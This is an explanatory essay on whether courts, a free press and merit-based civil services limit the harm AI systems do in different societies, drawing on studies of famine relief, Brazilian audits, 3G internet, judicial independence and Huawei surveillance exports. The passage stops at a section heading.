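# Institutional resilience and the harm AI does in different societies

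## How institutions can change the harm an AI capability does

Institutional resilience is the ability of a society's courts, press, civil service and similar bodies to prevent, expose, limit and repair harm. It is one possible explanation of why the same artificial intelligence (AI) system can do little damage in one country and a great deal in another. Alternatively, the two countries may differ in wealth, their governments may want different things from the technology, or journalists in one of them may simply have more freedom to report what goes wrong. Which explanation is right matters because AI developers and governments have begun to decide which countries may use the most capable models.

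Two hypothetical police forces buy the same software, which matches faces in street-camera footage against a national identity register and has the same error rate in both countries. One force works in a resilient country, with independent judges, a competitive press and officials whom a minister cannot easily dismiss, and the other works in a fragile country that has none of these.

In the resilient country, a procurement officer can refuse to sign the contract until the supplier says how often the software mistakes one person for another. A newspaper can publish the tender, and a court can rule that the police need a statute before they search everyone's photograph. Once the system is running, a police official can require a second piece of evidence before any arrest, and a judge can refuse a warrant that rests on a match alone. Newspapers do the least at this stage because they rarely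 hear about single errors. The problem starts to come to light when someone arrested by mistake finds a reporter, the reporter finds nine more such people, an official passes on a count of false matches, and a court makes the police hand over their logs. Judges and the ministry then do most of the repair. Judges quash convictions and award compensation, and the ministry deletes records and rewrites the rules. A year later, the press can check whether anyone has received the compensation.

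In a country with fragile institutions, the software makes the same mistakes as it does in a country with resilient ones, but people stay in prison because of them. Early interventions are worth more than late ones because compensation does not give back a year spent in prison. They also leave the least trace, because lists of AI harms don't include a purchase that an official quietly stopped.

### Wealth, democracy and state capacity

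This section concerns the recipient society, meaning the country or community that uses an AI system or feels its effects, wherever it was built. Recipient societies differ in wealth, state capacity and democracy, all of which are easy to confuse with resilience. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a way to score countries' readiness for AI risks, lists the three as separate indicators.

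Wealth can reduce harm without help from the courts. A rich government can bar its citizens from suing and still pay for better cameras, more accurate software and generous settlements. But wealth and good institutions usually occur together. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025), the World Bank's account of how it scores governments, cites cross-country evidence that the quality of governance strongly predicts income. Comparing resilient with fragile countries therefore often means comparing rich with poor ones, unless the researcher picks countries of similar income.

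Elections decide who rules, but they don't determine what a judge can stop the winner from doing. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), hosted by the University of Gothenburg, distinguishes an electoral principle from a liberal one. Under the electoral principle, rulers answer to voters. The liberal principle protects individuals and minorities through civil liberties, the rule of law and checks on executive power (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026, *V-Dem Methodology v16*). The paper mentions Liechtenstein before 2003, where citizens could organise and speak freely under an executive they had not elected.

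State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. An accurate identity register, trained police and a network that reaches every district will let a government find a kidnapper, but also everyone who attended a protest. Where rulers want repression, more capacity can make the same software more harmful, and protection has to come from constraints on the executive, meaning the courts, legislatures and other bodies that can stop or punish a government's abuse of power. The civil service contributes to both capacity and resilience. It supplies capacity when it carries out ministers' decisions, and resilience when officials can refuse an unlawful order or report an error without losing their jobs. Resilience also requires some capacity, because a court order to release a prisoner has little effect if prisons don't obey it.

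### Resilience as a moderator

A moderator is a condition that changes how large an effect one thing has on another. Jiang and colleagues cite an example from public health. Rajkumar and Swaroop (2008) found that governance moderated the effect of public health spending, which reduced child mortality only in countries with strong governance.

For AI the same idea fits in one line:

H = a + bC + cR + dCR

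H is harm, C is the capability of the AI system and R is institutional resilience, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant a is the harm when capability and resilience are both zero. The coefficient b is the harm that each unit of capability adds when resilience is zero, and c is the effect of resilience on harm unrelated to AI. The last term, dCR, makes the effect of capability depend on resilience, so one more unit of capability adds b + dR units of harm.

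To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose b = 10 and d = −8. In a fragile society with R = 0.1, a unit of capability adds 10 − 0.8 = 9.2 units of harm. In a resilient one with R = 0.9, it adds 10 − 7.2 = 2.8. If d were zero, the capability would add the same harm everywhere, and resilient countries would suffer less harm only through c, for reasons unrelated to AI. Showing that good courts reduce the harm AI does therefore requires evidence about d, and a finding that countries with good courts suffer less harm overall is not enough.

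Whether a moderator shows up depends on whether researchers compare amounts or proportions. If fraud cases rise from 10 to 15 in one country after a new tool arrives, and from 100 to 150 in another, both have risen by half, but the increases are 5 and 50 cases. The equation can show the same difference. With a = 100, c = −80, and b and d as before, it factors into H = (100 − 80R)(1 + 0.1C). Each unit of capability then adds a tenth of the harm that the society would have had without AI, so resilience changes the amount added but not the proportion. Harm starts at 92 and rises by 9.2 in the fragile society, and starts at 28 and rises by 2.8 in the resilient one.

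The right scale depends on the question. A ministry that must compensate victims needs the absolute amount. Someone studying whether courts weaken the technology's effect, or whether the country simply had less fraud to begin with, should also look at proportions. Researchers should not choose a scale because it gives the more striking answer.

### Selection and reporting bias

Two errors can produce a convincing d where none exists, or hide a real one. One is selection, which occurs when societies that adopt a technology already differed from those that did not, and an observer mistakes that difference for an effect of the technology. For example, a government that buys surveillance equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, may have planned a crackdown before it signed the contract. If arrests of activists then rise, some of the increase would have happened without the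 equipment. Comparing arrests before and after the purchase does not remove the problem if arrests were already rising faster in the countries that went on to buy.

Reporting bias is the tendency of recorded harm to be higher where the press and courts are free to record it. It can reverse a ranking of societies by harm. In the invented example, the fragile society suffers 9.2 units of harm and the resilient one 2.8. If reporters and judges bring one fifth of the harm to light in the fragile society and nine tenths in the resilient one, the record contains about 1.8 units for the fragile society and 2.5 for the resilient one, so the resilient society looks worse.

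Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that some strong institutions may make the record less complete, although that example assumes they always make it fuller. The title alludes to ministers in imperial China who gained power over emperors by controlling which papers reached the throne. Niu worries that modern administrations, especially ones that use AI to sort files and draft decisions, can absorb failures before the public hears of them.

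To examine this, Niu collected yearly data on ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. The outcome was whether the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that draws on press and investigative reports, listed any incident for a country in a given year. The main predictor was the country's score the previous year on the United Nations' Online Service Index, which measures how far a government has moved its services online. Using the previous year's score left 80 country-years. Niu compared each country with itself over time, which removes fixed differences such as legal tradition, and allowed for a steady trend across the years.

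The coefficient on online services was −1.004, with a standard error of 0.498. On the index's usual scale of 0 to 1, a rise of 0.1 would be associated with a drop of about ten percentage points in the chance of any recorded incident. A second method, a conditional logit, also gave a negative coefficient (−6.337, standard error 3.190). Niu found almost no association between online services and the number of incidents per million people (−0.018, standard error 0.124).

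This evidence is weak. The main estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and with ten countries its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −2.1 to 0.1, which includes zero. The logit result is significant at the 5 per cent level, but it uses only six countries and 48 observations, because the method drops any country that had an incident every year or never had one. One unusual country could change either result. It is also unclear why Niu describes the incident-rate estimate as conditional on an incident having come to light but reports it for all 80 country-years, including those with no incident.

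Even if the finding were solid, it would bear on resilience only indirectly. The sample contains no autocracies or poor countries, and online services are a part of state capacity, distinct from free courts or newspapers. Niu also concedes that the data cannot distinguish an administration that has fewer incidents from one that reports fewer. The study is still a useful warning that institutions can move the number of recorded incidents in opposite directions. A free press should raise it, and an efficient bureaucracy may lower it, either by preventing failures or by hiding them. In a country that has both, we can learn very little about H from the count alone.

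### How researchers score institutions

R needs a measure too. Most comparative work takes it from one of three sources, all of which lean on human judgement.

V-Dem recruits about five experts for each country and topic, and normally wants at least three of them to be nationals or permanent residents of the country. The experts answer questions on ordered scales, such as 0 to 4 for how fairly the media treat the opposition. Because experts may apply these scales differently, a statistical model estimates how strict and how reliable each expert is and adjusts the scores. The model can compare experts because some rate several countries and many rate the same short invented cases. Coppedge and colleagues admit that even hundreds of experts who rate several countries do not fully solve the problem of comparing countries, and that experts judge their own countries more harshly.

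V-Dem's liberal democracy index combines an electoral score P with a liberal score L, as 0.25P^1.585 + 0.25L + 0.5P^1.585 × L. A country with strong legal protections (L = 0.8) and poor elections (P = 0.3) therefore gets about 0.30. V-Dem's separate scores for the judiciary are a better measure of whether judges can stop a ministry.

The Worldwide Governance Indicators combine 35 sources, including surveys of households and firms, into six scores, among them rule of law, government effectiveness, and voice and accountability. Jiang and colleagues describe a model that treats each source as a noisy signal and gives more weight to the less noisy ones. The model's margins of error are wide. For 2024, the differences in scores were statistically significant for somewhat over 60 per cent of country pairs. V-Dem and the press freedom index are both among the 35 sources, so agreement between the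 three measures is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom organisation, compiles the World Press Freedom Index, which covers political, economic, legal, social and security conditions. Since 2022 its score, from 0 to 100, has combined experts' answers to a questionnaire with what The Communication Initiative describes as a tally of abuses against journalists. UNRIC's *Press Freedom Index* (2026), a United Nations summary, reports that the latest average is the lowest in 25 years, though the method changed during that period. Rajpurohit's *Press freedom index* (2023) reported that India had dropped to 161st of 180, below Afghanistan, and that its government called the index "non-transparent". The tally of abuses can also understate repression, because a regime that has closed the independent papers has fewer journalists left to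 attack.

Experts' scores may also reflect a shared mood. Little and Meng's *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* found little sign of global democratic decline in objective indicators, such as how incumbents fare in elections, and suggested that coders' bias might explain part of the gap between those indicators and expert scores. *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, by Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), tested this idea on 334 V-Dem experts, half of whom answered a question about democracy worldwide before assessing their own country. That half was slightly gloomier about local democracy than the other half, at 0.31 against 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, but chance could explain the difference. They were also gloomier about local restaurants, which the team had included as a check, by a statistically significant 0.08. The results are reassuring about democracy scores, though several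 of the researchers help to run V-Dem and only about a fifth of its experts took part.

Outsiders cannot easily audit an individual V-Dem score because, as the political scientist Maerz points out, V-Dem's experts do not record the facts behind their judgements. Using a language model instead introduces other biases. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) had two 2024 models answer V-Dem's questions. GPT-4o rated about 80 per cent of countries lower than the human experts did, while Llama-3.1 rated 97 per cent of countries higher.

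For research on AI, the more serious risk is circularity. An expert who has just read about a scandal over police software may give a lower score to the courts that failed to prevent it, so the score for R partly reflects H. Using scores from before the software was introduced avoids most of this problem. But those scores are still national averages, and a country with a respectable average can have a police force that no judge supervises. The World Bank warns on its *Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2025) page that the scores are often too coarse to guide specific reforms in a particular country.

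## What courts, a free press and a civil service have been shown to prevent

Long before AI systems were widely used, economists and political scientists studied what institutions prevent. Their evidence comes from famines, floods, stolen public money and elected leaders who tried to stay in power permanently. These happened in places with both strong and weak institutions, so researchers could ask whether the institutions affected the amount of damage.

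### Newspapers, radio and mobile internet

The economist Amartya Sen argued that a free press and contested elections prevent famine. Rulers do not go hungry in a famine, so they have little personal reason to act quickly. An elected government that faces critical newspapers has more reason to act, because voters will read about the deaths and may vote it out. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Sen and Jean Drèze contrasted India with China. A famine in China killed between 16.5 and 29.5 million people from 1958 to 1961, when the country had neither free elections nor free newspapers. India has had no major famine since independence in 1947.

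After 1880, the British colonial administration in India had detailed Famine Codes, which told local officials to watch for failing harvests and rising food prices and explained how to respond. Major famines still followed in 1896–97, 1899–1900 and 1943, under a government that Indian voters could not remove if it ignored the codes.

Neither comparison shows how much the press contributed. India and China differed in many ways besides their newspapers, and independence brought India elections, a new government and a growing regional press at the same time. *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (Besley and Burgess, 2002) compared 16 major Indian states between 1958 and 1992 to isolate the effect of newspapers. Every state held elections, but newspaper circulation varied widely, from high in Kerala to low in Bihar.

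Their theory assumes a politician who cares only about re-election and whose work voters cannot see directly. Newspapers raise the share of vulnerable voters who learn that the politician helped in a crisis, so each extra bit of effort wins more votes. The politician adds effort until any more would improve the chance of re-election too little to be worth it. A politician who is certain to win or certain to lose gains nothing from effort and makes none, however many newspapers people read. The theory therefore implies that a lively press does little good where election results are already certain.

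To test the theory, Besley and Burgess compared the amount of food each state government distributed and its spending on disaster relief with falls in food production and flood damage to crops. Their regression has the same form as the equation H = a + bC + cR + dCR, with the government's response in place of harm, the failed harvest or flood in place of AI capability, and newspaper circulation in place of resilience. Like Niu, they compared each state with itself over time.

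After a 10 per cent fall in food production, public food distribution rose by 1 per cent in an Indian state with median newspaper circulation and by 2.28 per cent in a state at the 75th percentile. Relief spending also responded more strongly to flood damage where circulation was higher. Papers in languages other than English and Hindi accounted for the whole effect, plausibly because poor villagers could read them and they covered the state government. State income had no detectable effect on either kind of relief, which is evidence against newspaper circulation being merely a proxy for wealth. However, the analysis compared each state with itself over time, so it could not show the effect of lasting income differences between states.

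Circulation might still reflect something else, such as active citizens who both read more and demand more. Papers owned by political parties tended to attract fewer readers, so Besley and Burgess used ownership to predict circulation. When they replaced actual circulation with the predicted figure, the estimated effect of newspapers grew larger. This method works only if ownership affects relief solely through circulation. I expect readers to doubt this, because a state where parties own many papers may have a different kind of politics altogether. The study also measures only the food and money handed out, not how many lives they saved.

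*Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) provides a cleaner test because it uses audits assigned by lottery. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities at random, auditing how they had spent federal money and publishing the findings. In São Francisco do Conde, for example, auditors found that the municipality had paid about 5 million reais for a road that should have cost about 1 million, and the contractor had given the mayor a flat. The study covers 373 municipalities whose mayors could stand again in October 2004. It compares those audited before the election with those audited afterwards that had the same number of corrupt violations. Only voters in the first group could have known the findings when they voted.

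The average audit made no significant difference to a mayor's chances of re-election, but the effect depended on what the auditors found. Publishing a report of two violations before the vote cut the mayor's chances by 7 percentage points, or 17 per cent, and a report of three cut them by almost 14 points. Where the municipality had one local radio station, a report of two violations cut them by 11 points. Where there was local radio and the auditors found no corruption, the mayor's chances rose by 17 points. Voters seem to have assumed that their mayor stole a certain amount, and to have thought better or worse of the mayor when they learned otherwise.

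The lottery determined when the auditors came, but not which mayors stole or which towns had a radio station, so towns with radio might differ in other ways that make voters harsher. When Ferraz and Finan allowed the effect to vary with education, population, urbanisation and political competition, the estimates barely changed. They had no direct evidence that voters heard about the audits, although press reports describe candidates using them in their campaigns. In Viçosa, Alagoas, a challenger showed the findings on a large screen in the town centre and won by 200 votes.

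Removing a corrupt mayor limits harm after the fact. Ferraz and Finan's *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* provides better evidence of prevention. It uses the same audits and finds that mayors who could stand again misappropriated 27 per cent less than those who could not. The gap was wider where people had less access to information. The Indian results suggest that elections and the press strengthen each other, but this finding suggests that the prospect of re-election can partly make up for a weak press. Some of the gap may also arise because second-term mayors have had more time to learn how to steal.

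*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) is the closest of these studies to AI because the shock it examines was a new technology. Third-generation (3G) mobile networks were the first that let people browse freely and watch video on their phones. The study combines maps of 3G coverage with Gallup interviews of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. It compares each region with itself over time and adjusts for changes that affected the whole world in a given year.

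Going from no 3G coverage to full coverage lowered the share of people with confidence in their national government by 6.3 percentage points. Coverage in the average region grew by 39 points over the decade, which implies a fall of 0.063 × 39, or about 2.5 points, from a mean of 51 per cent. But where the government censored the internet, 3G had no effect on confidence, even though it still brought more people online. Where the internet was free but the government controlled newspapers and television, confidence fell further than elsewhere. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, approval of the government rose.

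Several checks support the claim that 3G caused the average fall in approval. Older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts, did not reduce approval. Nor did 3G change confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet. Guriev and colleagues also used lightning, which damages equipment and slows the spread of networks, to predict 3G coverage. In the poorer half of countries, this method gave an effect about two and a half times the ordinary estimate. Lightning does not help isolate the effect of censorship, because governments choose whether to censor, and those that do may differ in many other ways. Direct censorship scores covered only 46 countries. The main analysis assumed that democracies without a score did not censor, though the results held without that assumption.

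It is harder to say whether the loss of confidence was a good thing. Some of it was deserved, because real corruption scandals changed people's opinions more in regions with 3G. But the researchers had no data on how much of it came from false stories. In Europe, a decade of 3G expansion cut the vote share of incumbent parties by 4.7 percentage points and raised that of right-wing populists by 4.6 points and left-wing populists by 3.6. Other opposition parties gained nothing, though some of them should have benefited too if voters had simply learned the truth about bad governments.

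### Courts

Exposure limits harm only if someone with power acts on it. In Brazil the voters did, but they had to wait for an election, whereas a court can act within days. On 27 January 2017 President Donald Trump signed an order barring nationals of seven countries from entering the United States, and officials began to detain people at airports. A judge in New York issued an emergency stay the next day, and on 3 February a judge in Washington State blocked the main parts of the order nationwide.

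Staton, Reenock and colleagues (2018), in *Can Courts be Bulwarks of Democracy?*, recount this episode but argue that courts have much of their effect before anyone sues. A leader who expects a challenge takes fewer steps that look like a breach of the rules. An opposition that expects a fair hearing reacts less aggressively to steps that look suspicious, and has less reason to take the dispute to the streets. This caution may also keep a government from doing something useful because it cannot explain its reasons in public. Staton and colleagues add that courts must accept some defiance of their orders, and that a certain amount can be healthy in a democracy.

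Deterrence of this kind is hard to detect in a single country, so researchers look for it across many. *Testing the Effects of Independent Judiciaries on the Likelihood of Democratic Backsliding* (Gibler and Randazzo, 2011) studied 163 countries between 1960 and 2000 and found that established independent courts prevent shifts towards authoritarian rule. Established courts also prevented the collapse of governments that were not democratic to begin with, so they may partly protect stability, which is not always good for people living under such governments.

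In *How democracies prevail*, Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021) examined separately what helps a democracy avoid autocratisation, a sustained decline in its democratic institutions, and what helps a democracy already in decline avoid a full breakdown. They counted a total fall of at least 0.10 on V-Dem's electoral democracy index as an episode of autocratisation, and found 96 episodes in democracies between 1900 and 2019. Of the 84 that had ended, only 19 stopped short of breakdown. The table gives their estimates for five conditions, with standard errors in brackets. A positive number means the condition is associated with greater resilience.

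| Condition | Avoiding decline | Avoiding breakdown once decline has begun |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial constraints on the executive | 1.52 (0.54) | 1.89 (0.70) |
| Legislative constraints on the executive | 0.08 (0.38) | −0.05 (0.48) |
| Income per person (log) | 0.33 (0.20) | 0.05 (0.32) |
| Past experience of democracy | 5.45 (1.04) | 3.33 (1.20) |
| Democracy in the region | −0.02 (0.87) | 4.77 (2.45) |

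These numbers come from probit models, which estimate the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, so they are not percentages and their sizes cannot be compared between columns. Courts are the only check on the executive clearly associated with the outcome at both stages. The practical difference is small at the first stage, because about 98 per cent of stable democracies avoid decline in any given year anyway. It is much larger once decline has begun, when countries with weak or middling judicial constraints face a far higher risk of breakdown than those with strong ones. Income is weakly associated with the outcome at the first stage and not at the second, so wealth alone does not account for the result.

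V-Dem's index of judicial constraints poses a serious difficulty because it covers both whether judges are independent and whether the executive obeys their rulings and respects the constitution. A leader who has no wish to seize power will obey the courts, and the country will then score well whether or not the judges held anyone back. Boese and colleagues used scores from the previous year, which helps only if the leader's intentions have changed since. V-Dem also supplies the data on democratic decline, so the same experts' impressions may influence both measures. Boese and colleagues make no firm causal claim, and their count stops in 2019. Youngs, writing after January 2025, notes that a small number of autocratising states have dramatically reversed course.

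### Why new courts may not protect as old ones do

Gibler and Randazzo also found that newly formed courts are associated with regime collapse, in democracies and non-democracies alike. One explanation is that a new court has the legal powers of an old one without the habits that make those powers effective. *Judges and Politicians*, a review of theories about judicial independence, describes Latin American supreme courts whose judges had secure terms on paper but still faced pressure to side with the executive or resign. In post-communist countries, politicians' habit of discussing cases with judges in private, known as "telephone law", undermined new courts designed to be insulated from politics.

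Governments can also influence judges through court budgets. According to DRG Links' *Judicial Backsliding* (2024), courts vulnerable to budget cuts align their rulings with whoever controls the budget. An executive can also weaken courts more easily when its party dominates the legislature, because doing so usually requires other bodies to cooperate.

Even a court with some history can weaken quickly if parties fight over its members. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal dated from 1982 and had become an important check after the transition to democracy. In June 2015 the governing party, which expected to lose seats in October, passed a law that let it replace five judges, including two whose terms would end only after the new parliament sat. Staton and colleagues write that the law would have given the party 14 of the 15 appointments, and that it set off a confrontation with the president and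 the incoming majority. The deterrence they describe depends on both sides expecting a fair hearing, and neither side can expect one if it believes its opponents have packed the tribunal.

The other explanation is selection. A ruler who may soon lose office might want independent judges as protection against revenge, while a ruler who feels secure has little use for them. Davis (2024), in *The Case for Independent Courts*, tested this idea in autocracies. According to a University of Wisconsin–Madison summary, Davis estimated each regime's risk of losing power in a given year from facts its leader could observe, and found that regimes at higher risk had more independent courts. If insecure regimes are the ones that create independent courts, new courts will appear just before collapses they did not cause.

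Davis's argument covers only autocracies, but something similar could happen in democracies, because a new constitutional court often comes with a new constitution, and young democracies are fragile whatever their courts do. The strong estimates for past democratic experience in the table are consistent with this explanation. Both explanations may be partly right, and Gibler and Randazzo's finding does not show that creating a court makes a country less stable.

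Courts can also succeed in countries that are poor or have a short democratic history. Malawi is one of the poorest countries in the world, and its 2019 election suffered from significant irregularities. *Mobile Internet and the Quality of Elections in Low Income Democracies* reports that the courts eventually overturned it.

### Civil servants hired on merit

Courts and newspapers mostly rely on what others have found. In Brazil, the findings came from teams of 10 to 15 federal auditors, who were hired through a competitive examination and paid well, so a mayor could not easily have offered them a better career. If mayors had appointed the auditors, local radio would have had far fewer findings to broadcast.

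Carl Dahlström, Victor Lapuente and Jan Teorell argue in *The Merit of Meritocratization* (2012) that recruiting officials on merit reduces corruption by separating their interests from those of politicians. Stealing public money usually takes both a politician and an official, and both have an interest in keeping quiet if the official owes his job to the politician. If officials are instead hired by examination and advance on their professional reputation, each side has something to lose from the other's corruption and a reason to expose it. Using expert surveys of civil services in 52 countries, the researchers found less corruption where governments recruited on merit. They found no comparable relationship for competitive salaries or secure careers.

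That second result raises a problem for a common view of resilience, which stresses protecting officials from dismissal. An official who got the job through a party may be impossible to fire and yet not want to report the party's abuses. Job security may still matter a good deal to the rare official who does object.

Causation could also run the other way, because corrupt politicians have good reason to keep giving jobs to friends. Experts who know that a country has little corruption may also assume that it hires on merit. Data from 52 countries at one point in time cannot rule out either possibility.

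In *Meritocratic Administration and Democratic Stability* (2014), Agnes Cornell and Victor Lapuente extend the argument from corruption to the survival of democracy. Where the winner of an election hands out thousands of public jobs, the losers' supporters lose their livelihoods as well as their influence. This gives the government a strong reason to bend the rules to stay in office, and the opposition a strong reason to try to remove it by force. Merit recruitment lowers the stakes for both sides. But a merit-based civil service is also easier to build and keep in a stable democracy, so the two would tend to occur together even if merit recruitment did not make democracy more stable.

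### Disasters and natural resources

Matthew Kahn's *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005) tested institutions as a whole, using data on disaster deaths in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Fewer people died in rich countries than in poor ones, even though rich countries did not have fewer earthquakes, floods and storms. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. The comparison is useful because governments have no influence over whether an earthquake happens, so the countries that have one are not self-selected, unlike those that buy surveillance equipment.

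Kahn's results don't fully separate the effect of institutions from the effect of wealth. Whether building codes save lives, for example, depends both on inspectors enforcing them and on builders being able to afford steel. But governments with weak institutions tend to count the dead less completely, so the true gap in deaths between countries with weak and strong institutions may be wider than the recorded one.

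Countries with a lot of oil or minerals often grow more slowly than countries without them. In *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik directly tested whether the effect of resources on growth depends on a country's institutions. They argued that resources draw talented people into whichever activity pays best. Under good institutions that is production, and the extra income helps the economy grow. When institutions are bad, fighting over the resource revenue pays better, and the country ends up poorer than it would have been without the resources.

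They examined growth in 87 countries between 1965 and 1990, and scored institutions from 0 to 1 on qualities such as the rule of law and the risk that the government seizes property. The estimated effect of resource exports, measured as a share of national income, was

effect on annual growth = −14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality

In a country with a score of 0.5, the effect is −14.34 + 7.70 = −6.64. Resource exports worth an extra tenth of national income would therefore lower growth by about 0.66 percentage points a year. The effect reaches zero at a score of 14.34 / 15.40, or about 0.93, and only 15 of the 87 countries scored higher.

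The same windfall does harm in one country and none in another, which is the pattern we would expect from AI if institutional resilience limits the harm it does. The threshold is less certain than its two decimal places suggest, because it is a ratio of two uncertain estimates. The scores for institutions also date from the 1980s, well into the period of growth they are meant to explain. By then, a country that had grown quickly since 1965 had money to improve its courts and a reputation that would impress the people scoring them.

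### What carries over to AI

The evidence applies most directly where a government uses AI on its own citizens. An agency that buys software to detect benefit fraud is subject to the same kinds of checks as a Brazilian municipality: auditors can inspect what it bought, local reporters can interview the people it wrongly accused, a judge can order it to stop, and voters can remove the minister. The studies of audits, newspapers and courts provide some support for each of these checks, though none of the studies involved software.

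Harm from abroad is harder for these institutions to prevent. Suppose a criminal group in another country uses cloned voices to cheat pensioners. Voters cannot remove the criminals, and local judges may have no power over them or over the company whose model they used. For the pensioners' government, the fraud is more like a flood, which it can respond to but has little power to stop. The Indian results therefore suggest that a local press will make the government quicker to warn people and compensate victims, but not that it will reduce the number of fraud attempts.

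Institutions also need time to act. A failed harvest gives officials weeks or months of warning, and the episodes of democratic decline that Boese and colleagues studied lasted nearly five years on average. Judges stopped the main parts of the American travel ban within about a week, which is fast for a court. But a fabricated recording of a candidate can reach millions of voters the night before an election, and a ruling a week later cannot change their votes. In such cases institutions can help mostly by deterring people beforehand or by acting afterwards, as in Malawi.

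Most of the older shocks were also familiar. The Famine Codes could list the signs of a coming famine, and Brazil's auditors knew what an inflated invoice looked like. But a person wrongly refused a loan by a scoring system may never learn that software made the decision, and a reporter may not know which records to ask for. An official with the technical training to read those records is then more useful than another newspaper, which would have nothing to report without the official's findings. Merit recruitment may help to attract such officials, but an examination in law or accounting will not test for the technical skills they need.

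If the findings on new courts also apply to new AI regulators and tribunals, these bodies will deter few people, even with legal powers, until they have won some cases and survived a change of government. In the meantime, an established court or audit office that learns to handle AI may offer better protection.

Finally, all of these studies treat institutions as unaffected by the shock, at least while it lasts. A drought does not damage the newspapers that report on it, but AI can flood a court with filings or a newsroom with convincing fakes, in which case R falls as C rises. An estimate of d from famines or earthquakes would then overstate how well strong institutions protect against harm from AI.

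## Chinese surveillance technology in autocracies and democracies

Huawei has sold similar equipment to dictatorships and to democracies with independent courts, so researchers can compare what different governments did with it. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) found that autocracies censored and monitored the internet more after they received Huawei technology, but found no clear or consistent change in democracies. The contrast is strong for internet shutdowns but weak for social media monitoring, the outcome closest to AI surveillance.

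### What Huawei supplied

The study uses records from AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese development finance. The records cover 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion. Most of the money was for telecommunications equipment, not modern AI. Communications projects, including a $300 million credit to Indonesia's state-owned telephone company, made up 90 per cent of the value.

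A telephone network can help a government repress people. Huawei's networks generally include devices that inspect the data passing through the network, and at least 18 countries have used these devices to censor the internet. Huawei also sells "Safe City" systems, which send footage from street cameras to police command centres and may include facial recognition. Because the company keeps its contracts secret, Carter and Carter could not tell how much of each project's money was spent on cameras and how much on ordinary phone equipment. They used a project's value as a rough guide to its sophistication.

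The researchers expected more repression in autocracies for two reasons. Since the Cold War, autocrats have lost power to elections and popular protest more often than to coups, so they have a strong motive to stop their opponents from organising. They also face fewer courts, legislatures and newspapers that could stop them from misusing surveillance technology. Only the second reason concerns institutional resilience. Either reason could explain a difference between autocracies and democracies, so finding one does not show that institutions caused it.

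### How the study built its comparisons

Huawei's customers were on average poorer and more populous than other countries and received more Chinese aid. To deal with this selection problem, Carter and Carter used generalized synthetic control, a statistical method that predicts how much repression each recipient would have had without Huawei.

For an autocracy that received Huawei technology, the method first finds trends shared by other autocracies that never received it, such as a general rise in internet filtering as more people go online. It then uses at least five years of the recipient's history before the project to estimate how strongly that country followed each trend. Projecting the trends forward gives a predicted score for every later year. The estimated effect is the actual score minus the predicted one, averaged over recipients and years.

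Suppose, with invented numbers, that filtering in one autocracy has always moved one and a half times as much as the shared trend. If the trend rises by 0.2 after the Huawei project, the method predicts a rise of 0.3 for this country. If filtering actually rises by 0.7, the estimated effect is 0.4. A simpler method that assumes every country follows the trend equally would predict a rise of 0.2 and estimate the effect at 0.5.

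Carter and Carter used a method called matrix completion. It treats the scores that recipients would have had without Huawei as blanks in a table of countries and years, and fills them in from patterns in the rest of the table. They also adjusted for protests, coups, presidential elections, income and access to electricity.

They modeled democracies separately, comparing them only with one another, and set the cutoff between democracies and autocracies at 0.42 on V-Dem's electoral democracy index. That index mainly measures elections and political freedoms, so it is an imperfect substitute for a measure of courts or the civil service.

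### More repression in autocracies

The outcomes are also V-Dem scores, and higher numbers mean more repression. Experts judged how often each government filtered political content online, how often it shut down the internet, how closely it monitored social media, and how likely it was to arrest someone for a political post.

The first two columns of figures in the table give the estimated effects for countries that received at least $250,000 in a single year, with standard errors in brackets. The next column subtracts the effect in democracies from the effect in autocracies, and the last does the same for transfers of at least $1 million. Carter and Carter report the separate estimates but not these differences. The standard errors of the differences assume that the errors for the two groups of countries are independent.

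| Outcome | Autocracies | Democracies | Difference, $250,000 | Difference, $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | 0.279 (0.088) | 0.140 (0.059) | 0.139 (0.106) | 0.322 (0.107) |
| Internet shutdowns | 0.317 (0.083) | −0.117 (0.108) | 0.434 (0.136) | 0.558 (0.169) |
| Social media monitoring | 0.275 (0.122) | 0.205 (0.110) | 0.070 (0.164) | 0.192 (0.213) |
| Arrests for online content | 0.194 (0.062) | −0.093 (0.152) | 0.287 (0.164) | 0.387 (0.192) |

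Carter and Carter compare these numbers with the existing gap between autocracies and democracies. The average filtering score was 0.94 in autocracies, about the level of Uganda in 2021, and −1.28 in democracies, about the level of Canada or Germany, a gap of 2.22. They report that Huawei transfers raised filtering, shutdowns and monitoring in autocracies by 20 to 25 per cent of the gap, and arrests by about 10 per cent.

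Those percentages fit the larger projects better than the smaller ones. For filtering, the estimate is about 13 per cent of the gap (0.279 / 2.22) at the $250,000 threshold and about 22 per cent (0.481 / 2.22) at $10 million. The effects took a year or two to appear and then held steady or grew slightly. After ten years, shutdowns in autocracies had risen by about 35 per cent of the gap.

Carter and Carter describe the effects in democracies as minimal, at just 3 per cent of the gap between autocracies and democracies. That figure is too low for some outcomes. The filtering estimate in the table is about 6 per cent of the gap. For monitoring, an effect of 0.205 is about 11 per cent of the gap in 2000, when average scores were 0.61 in autocracies and −1.30 in democracies.

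### How firm the contrast is

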